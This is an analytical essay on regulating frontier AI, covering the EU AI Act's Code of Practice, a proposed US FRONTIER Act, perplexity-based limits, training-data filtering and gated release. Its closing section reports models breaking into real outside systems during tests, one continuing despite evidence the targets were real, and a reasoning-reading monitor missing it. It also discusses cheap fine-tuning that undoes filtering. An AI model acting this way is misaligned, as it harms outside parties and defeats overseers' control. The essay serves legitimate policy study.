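The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

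A company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its test scores and the number of businesses that use it. This partly answers Newsom's complaint that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. But a model built for one narrow task, such as designing proteins, may not count as general-purpose.

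The Act gives providers, the companies behind these models, four main duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify which tests are sufficient or how much risk may remain. Independent experts prepared a Code of Practice that contains much of that detail, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

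### How the Code turns a capability into a duty

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it agrees to identify and analyse risks, compare the results with limits set in advance, and then decide whether to go ahead.

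The provider starts by listing the ways its model could cause large-scale harm. The list must always include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

It then looks for the sources of each risk. These include the model's capabilities, its propensities and its *affordances*, which are what the model is connected to and allowed to do. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software (a capability), tends to look for a way around any barrier (a propensity), and has an internet connection and permission to run commands without approval (affordances). An accidental attack on a hospital is much more likely with all of these than with any one of them.

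An affordance closely resembles a design feature. A company can disconnect a model from the internet about as easily as a video app can switch off autoplay, without changing the model's knowledge. Changing a propensity usually takes more training, and removing a capability is harder still. Because the Code covers affordances, propensities and capabilities, a provider cannot avoid its commitments by showing that no engineer built the dangerous capability.

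To analyse a risk, the provider works out how the harm could happen, tests the model on the critical steps, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out an ability. After release, the provider keeps monitoring the model and updates its analysis.

Outside evaluators must also test the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A provider can skip outside testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. The second exception is risky because the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores could respond very differently to someone who asks for help with a poison.

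The provider compares its results with risk tiers that it has defined itself. Each tier must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For chemical weapons, a provider might test how many steps of a harmless practice task novices can complete with the model's help.

| Tier | Steps that novices complete | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
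| 1 | Under 40% | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | 40% to 70% | Filters, identity checks and strong protection for the weights |
| 3 | Over 70% | No release until the company has better safeguards |

Suppose novices complete 36% of the steps with a new model. That result is in tier 1, but the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that better prompting would have raised the score. With a margin of five percentage points, the provider would treat the model as tier 2.

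In the last step, signatories commit to deciding "whether or not to proceed" (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. They may proceed only if the remaining risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then assess the risks again. Reaching tier 2 therefore does not make a model unlawful. As under SB 1047, a company could sell the nerve-agent assistant without removing its chemistry capability if safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

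The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. The provider proposes its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A lax company could move the start of tier 2 from 40% to 60%. The AI Office would then have to explain why 60% was too high, and that argument would be much like one about reasonable care.

The Code may also affect lawsuits in other countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. An American plaintiff could cite it as evidence of good practice, even against a company that had not signed it. A developer that followed the Code could cite it too, but the 1932 tugboat ruling suggests that compliance would not excuse it from taking a cheap further precaution.

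### What became enforceable in 2026

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the duties on general-purpose models came into force on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

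The Commission can enforce the duties in the Act but not the Code, which is voluntary. ALLAI describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses to sign has to show by other means that it has met the same duties.

The main gap concerns timing. The Code calls for signatories to assess a model at several points during development, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Those duties may not cover a model used only inside the company, even if it is the company's most capable model.

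### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is narrower than the June draft of the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the stand-alone bill from that draft. It had not become law by early December 2026 and appears to have stayed in committee.

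The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
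|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also follow a published safety framework; hire an auditor every year; regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

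The bill therefore combines a model-based trigger like SB 1047's with the company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. A start-up that trains one huge model has light duties, and a giant company that trains only small models has none.

The computing threshold may already be too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. These models included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

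Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its safety framework would only have to cover its *frontier models*, so it could leave out some of the company's most capable products. The Department of Commerce, which would run the system, could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the threshold but not lower it. The EU's approach is better suited to efficiently trained models, since its threshold is lower and the Commission can add models by name.

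### Catastrophic risk and acceptable mitigation

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- provide help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
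- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The nerve-agent assistant would fit this definition if the poisoning could foreseeably injure more than 50 people at the concert and the assistant's advice went beyond what was publicly available.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would write a framework with its own thresholds for deciding whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". It would test every frontier model against these thresholds and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. These provisions resemble the Code's risk tiers, but the bill covers internal use more clearly than EU law does.

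The bill departs from the Code in defining how much risk is acceptable. Mitigation is acceptable when it is "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test resembles Learned Hand's formula but can give a different result.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk. Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of catastrophe by spending $50 million on better safeguards.

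| Standard | Comparison | Result without the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's formula | The safeguards cost $50 million and remove $1 billion of expected harm | Negligent |
| The bill's definition | The benefits are $10 billion and the expected harm is $2 billion | Acceptable |

In effect, the bill applies Hand's formula to only one precaution, withholding the model altogether. The burden of that precaution is the loss of all the model's benefits, so a very useful model could pass despite a serious danger that its developer could have fixed cheaply. The definition also does not depend on who receives the benefits, so most of them might go to the developer and its customers while strangers bear the risk.

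The rest of the bill might limit this problem, because frameworks have to describe how the developer incorporates widely accepted best practices, and the department could require particular safeguards. But a standard of reasonable care would cover easy precautions directly.

### Independent evaluation

Every very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards keep risk to an acceptable level. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information, such as an unexpected ability, invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

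The developer would have two weeks to explain how it was addressing any recommended corrections. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether those actions were adequate, and the government would receive that opinion. But the section on verification does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer could respond on time, be told its actions were inadequate, and continue without making the corrections, unless the department's rules required corrective action or the danger justified an emergency order.

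Companies that pay for their own inspection have a reason to choose a lenient verifier. The bill's main protection against this is that the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. Verifiers therefore have a reason to recommend too many precautions rather than too few.

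Lawsuits would add little to that incentive. People injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might persuade cautious experts to become verifiers, but a merely careless verifier would lose at most its licence and clients.

### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model, certain users or certain purposes, and it could depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. If a model were dangerous only because people could use it anonymously, the Secretary could stop anonymous access without restricting other customers. The order would normally cover modified versions too, so a developer could not avoid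 it by fine-tuning the model.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

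These procedures would replace improvised decisions like the federal restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Federal bodies could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the section. That would give developers more certainty but slow an agency that found a danger before the Secretary did.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so a literal reading would let the Secretary act very early. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", in which the disaster itself is close.

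The penalties reflect how serious each breach is:

- Operating without the required registration would cost a large developer $10,000 a day.
- Breaking the rules on reporting, frameworks, audits or verification would cost up to $1 million per violation per day.
- Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 as one of the bill's targets. But the bill would preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence, so a court could still find a developer negligent for omitting a $50 million precaution, even if a verifier had called the overall risk acceptable.

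States are already pursuing developers over what happens in testing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Under the bill, a case like this would be more likely to survive if it relied on general law rather than SB 53.

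### A limit on general ability

Both the Code and the FRONTIER Act depend on someone thinking of a dangerous ability and testing for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limiting AI's overall ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, 2026, they argue that human control is a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans.

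In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal: AI companies would agree on a series of limits, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman want a shared rule because a company that slows down alone falls behind. They say that when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, it did so at "a real competitive cost".

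They suggest measuring ability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The test records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

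(1/2 × 1/8 × 1/32)^(1/3) = (1/512)^(1/3) = 1/8

Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so here it is 8. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which for this passage is ln 8, or about 2.08.

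OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. He also published OpenAI's scores, which the company measures on internal code that it keeps out of training. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

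| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Expected further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the score accompanied very large changes in what models could do. This supports Pachocki's view that the score tracks something important, but it also makes it hard to choose a limit on the score. In thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would not know how the difference affected a model's ability to help someone make chemical weapons.

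Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power. If a company trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing power, the model may fall below a threshold like the FRONTIER Act's, but its perplexity will be the same. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal comment that thezvi quotes.

The proposal is only an outline. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but do not specify where it should be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

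### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it alone.

His first objection is that loss measures a model only after pretraining, so it does not reflect what the model learns later from reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904. A limit on loss would have treated them the same, although GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5.

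OpenAI's figures also support this. thezvi observes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan also warns that if a limit meant to make AI safer stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that taught ChatGPT to flatter its users.

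*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best such models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, and a limit could slow progress even less because companies would try harder to improve models in other ways.

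Another objection is that companies could manipulate the score, and even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Each company uses its own private code as the test, and a company with unusually predictable code will have a lower loss. The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving the whole passage a probability of 1/1,024. If the first divides it into ten tokens, its perplexity is 2, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. If the second divides it into five, its perplexity is 4, because (1/4)⁵ is also 1/1,024.

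Regulators could solve some of these problems by choosing a secret test text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and also using independent testers, and thinks regulatory scrutiny might discourage manipulation. Even with these measures, perplexity would not reflect what a model learned after pretraining.

### Capability, risk and general ability compared

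The Code's risk tiers specify particular dangerous capabilities, the FRONTIER Act's mitigation standard concerns a level of risk, and a perplexity limit applies to general ability.

| | Dangerous capability | Level of risk | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider checks | Whether testers can draw out the ability | Estimates of harms and benefits | How well the model predicts a test text |
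| Ways to comply | Stay below the tier or add the safeguards it requires | Reduce the risk or increase the benefit | Stop improving pretraining until the limit moves |
| Likeliest way to miss a danger | Nobody tests for the right ability | The estimates are too optimistic | The ability comes from later training |

Two companies might sell the same model, which can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. One checks its customers' identities, filters questions about weapons and closes suspicious accounts, while the other does none of this. Both companies would get the same result under a perplexity limit, because their models have the same score. Both models would also reach the same tier under the Code, but only the careful company would have the safeguards that the tier requires. The careful company would also be in a better position under the FRONTIER Act's standard, though the careless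 one might still pass if its model were useful enough.

Under the Code, a measured capability triggers the duty, and the provider then has to justify its safeguards and its decision to proceed. This leaves the most room for judging reasonable care, because a regulator can examine whether the tests were serious, whether the safety margin was large enough, and whether the provider ignored an inexpensive precaution. The FRONTIER Act allows much the same inquiry into a company's framework and monitoring, but its definition of acceptable mitigation makes the final judgement depend on total benefits.

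A perplexity limit would leave the least room for judgement, which is part of its appeal. A company either exceeds the limit or does not, so nobody has to argue about what was reasonable. Somebody would still have to decide later whether safeguards were good enough to let companies exceed the limit, and the proposal does not yet include a standard for that decision.

Perplexity could be more useful as a warning than as a limit. An unusually large improvement in the score would be a good reason to repeat every test for dangerous abilities, including those an earlier model had passed easily. If a developer saw such an improvement and still relied on its old results, that decision would be hard to defend under any standard of care.

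## What developers can change: training data, test conditions and release

A duty triggered by a dangerous ability helps only if the developer can do something about it. The developer might keep certain material out of training, add safeguards to the finished model, withhold the weights, or isolate the model while testing it. Several developers and research groups tried these precautions in 2025 and 2026 and published the results.

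### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights that it planned to publish for anyone to download. Moonshot built it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning.

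For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It tested this version and another trained with the security material. In each test, the model received a program's source code, such as the Linux kernel's, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, it had to exploit the flaw and run its own code on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models for comparison.

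| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot could compare versions of the model with and without one ingredient, much as an app developer could turn off autoplay for half of its users. Removing the ingredient made only a small difference, and the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. An attacker with ten recent flaws to exploit could expect about eight working attacks from the released model, compared with nine from the version with the ingredient.

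One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so the cuts could not affect anything K3 had learned in pretraining. Another is that breaking software takes much the same understanding as writing it. Maier says nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security exercises he describes. A company chooses such exercises, so a court could trace at least part of this ability to a specific decision.

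The model still codes well after the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring how much coding ability the model lost would require the uncut version's score on the same test. The cuts also made the model less useful to defenders, since a company checking its old code for flaws would prefer the more skilful version.

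A regulator could require a developer to remove attack exercises from training and to report the model's scores with and without them. The main extra expense would be the computing power to train a second version for comparison. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison, which would be much better evidence than a company's unsupported statement that it had filtered its data.

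It is unclear whether the cuts amounted to reasonable care. Moonshot defends them by saying that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But K3, which scored 33.3%, was already dangerous. TechInformed reports that British and American government testers found it capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it a way in. Moonshot also leaves out of its comparison that the makers of closed models can monitor their customers and close accounts.

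### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

Researchers have had more success filtering the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents relevant to biological weapons. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

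The filter flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a set list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. A less strict version passed flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small AI classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took about 0.8% as much computing power as training the model.

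O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In one format, where the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They performed about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the older safeguards.

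A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the summary of a scientific paper along with a question about it, the models answered well. A post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much.

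Filtering also seems not to work on propensities. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to obey a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, a developer could not stop ChatGPT from flattering users by deleting flattering text from its training data.

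The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This may help explain Moonshot's modest result, since exploiting flaws is a narrow use of a skill the company wanted to keep.

### Later studies of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and passages, because a harmless article can contain a few sentences that teach a dangerous capability. Models can learn from such fragments, as when an early language model picked up basic French from scraps of it in English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

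Rathi and Radford's filter became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power only about thirtyfold. They also trained the filtered model to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must understand a topic to recognize which questions to refuse.

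*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same capability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with up to 3 billion weights.

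| Study | Effect on the target ability | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | At chance on one format of biology question | No loss observed on unrelated tests |
| Rathi and Radford | Around chance on medical exam questions | No noticeable loss on other subjects |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Larger models gained only 36% as much skill on viral mutations | Larger models gained 99% as much skill on non-viral mutations |

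Maiwald and colleagues also measured what it would cost an attacker to reverse the filtering. For their largest model, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks in about 17 hours on two chips, or about 8.5 chip-hours per attack. At $5 per chip-hour, one attack costs about $43.

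Filtering training data can be more than ten times as durable as other safeguards and still be broken for less than the price of a pair of shoes. That cost estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the skill. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering would therefore be more effective against a lone amateur than against a state laboratory.

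All these models were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and none could have guided anyone through making a weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also lists as unsolved whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from data that has passed a filter. A developer might therefore delete every document on chemical weapons from the nerve-agent assistant's training data, and the model could still work out much of the answer from ordinary chemistry.

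A court could nevertheless name filtering as a precaution. Filtering is known to take about 1% of the computing power used for training, and the developer also loses the documents it filters out. Rathi and Radford observe that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, so a developer that failed to filter would have to repeat its most expensive stage of training. A duty that began only at release would come too late for the developer to avoid repeating that stage.

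### One model under two names

Anthropic instead left the ability in the model and restricted who could use it. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. To use Mythos, an organisation must apply through a verification programme and show that it does beneficial work in one of those fields.

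The arrangement began in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards in that first version passed questions on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing them. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

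That figure is the best available measure of how much the precaution burdened customers. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 40,000 of a million sessions, that 1,000 sessions are malicious, and that the safeguards catch 900 of these. In the other 39,100 interrupted sessions, about 98% of the total, people who meant no harm would get a somewhat worse answer. Under Learned Hand's formula, a court would have to add up those small losses, the cost of checking applicants and the delay to honest researchers, and compare the total with the attacks prevented.

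Developers can also reduce a safeguard's false alarms over time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that the company later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially. Anthropic could do this without building a new model, much as a video company might change when autoplay is available.

Safeguards like these are design features in the ordinary sense. They are identifiable, the company chose them, and it sells the same weights with different levels of protection. But they fall outside the Kids Online Safety Act's narrower definition.

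Product liability law suits them better. If another company sold equally capable software to anonymous customers without such checks, a victim could point to Fable as a reasonable alternative design. The company might answer that its tools were less accurate than Anthropic's or that its customers needed unrestricted help, but it could hardly claim that nobody knew how to sell a powerful model with these protections.

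Having a safeguard does not prove that it works. Rathi and Radford warn that people have found easy ways around even the separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. A regulator that required safeguards would also have to require attempts to break them. With Mythos, part of the risk moves to the approval process, where a careless reviewer could give the fuller version to a criminal with a convincing website.

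### When the weights are public

Fable's safeguards last only while Anthropic keeps the weights private, since users could otherwise remove them. In June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. But anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by the end of the year performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, even with Moonshot's cuts, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

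A duty over design features covers little once a model's weights are public. That leaves the developer's choices about what to put into training and whether or when to publish. A court could examine both under negligence law, and a regulator could ask the developer to delay release. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at attacking computer systems, and it regards this gap as advance notice. Defenders can use the closed models during those months to find and repair flaws in their systems.

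Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and they let independent researchers study how models work. Waiting a few months to release the weights would postpone these benefits but not end them, so it is a milder precaution than a ban on publication.

Developers may eventually be able to separate a capability more cleanly from the rest of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can then keep the full model for trusted users and remove those weights from the version everyone else uses. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and giving approved users a separate database of the missing information. Either method would make the dangerous knowledge something like a removable part, which a duty written for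 features would fit much better.

### Break-ins during testing

None of these precautions would help someone a model harmed before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration mistake.

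Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model entered other people's accounts but stopped once it identified the accounts as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first report, in July, had named Irregular as the outside firm that ran the test environment.

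These incidents arose from tests that Anthropic runs before release, so a duty limited to released products would not have covered them, but an ordinary negligence claim could. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security", and a victim's lawyer might describe them in similar terms.

The obvious precaution was to disconnect the test machines from the internet and check that they were disconnected. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolating the machines would not have changed the models, so it was far easier to separate from them than any ability, and a routine connection check takes very little effort. Investigating the incidents afterwards took much more work. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and gave the evaluator METR wide access for at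 least eight weeks.

Clearer instructions were another easy option. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It kept attacking despite increasingly strong evidence that its surroundings were real, until that evidence was unambiguous.

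These re-runs are useful to a court because they test a cause directly. Investigators return the model to one moment, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently. A model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence, much as a company's would be. In July, Anthropic relied largely on the models' written reasoning and concluded that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had been too ready to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and it regretted the earlier claim.

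Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models, which would have weakened any argument that it did not foresee such behaviour, although its tests before release had not revealed misconduct this serious. Connecting an automated attacker to the internet is also dangerous even when the model follows its instructions perfectly, because it might still attack the wrong machine.

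A developer could not reasonably run these tests with every safeguard switched on, because they measure what the model can do without them. Total isolation would not suit every test either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate exercise, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too. For tests that need a connection, a regulator could require a monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

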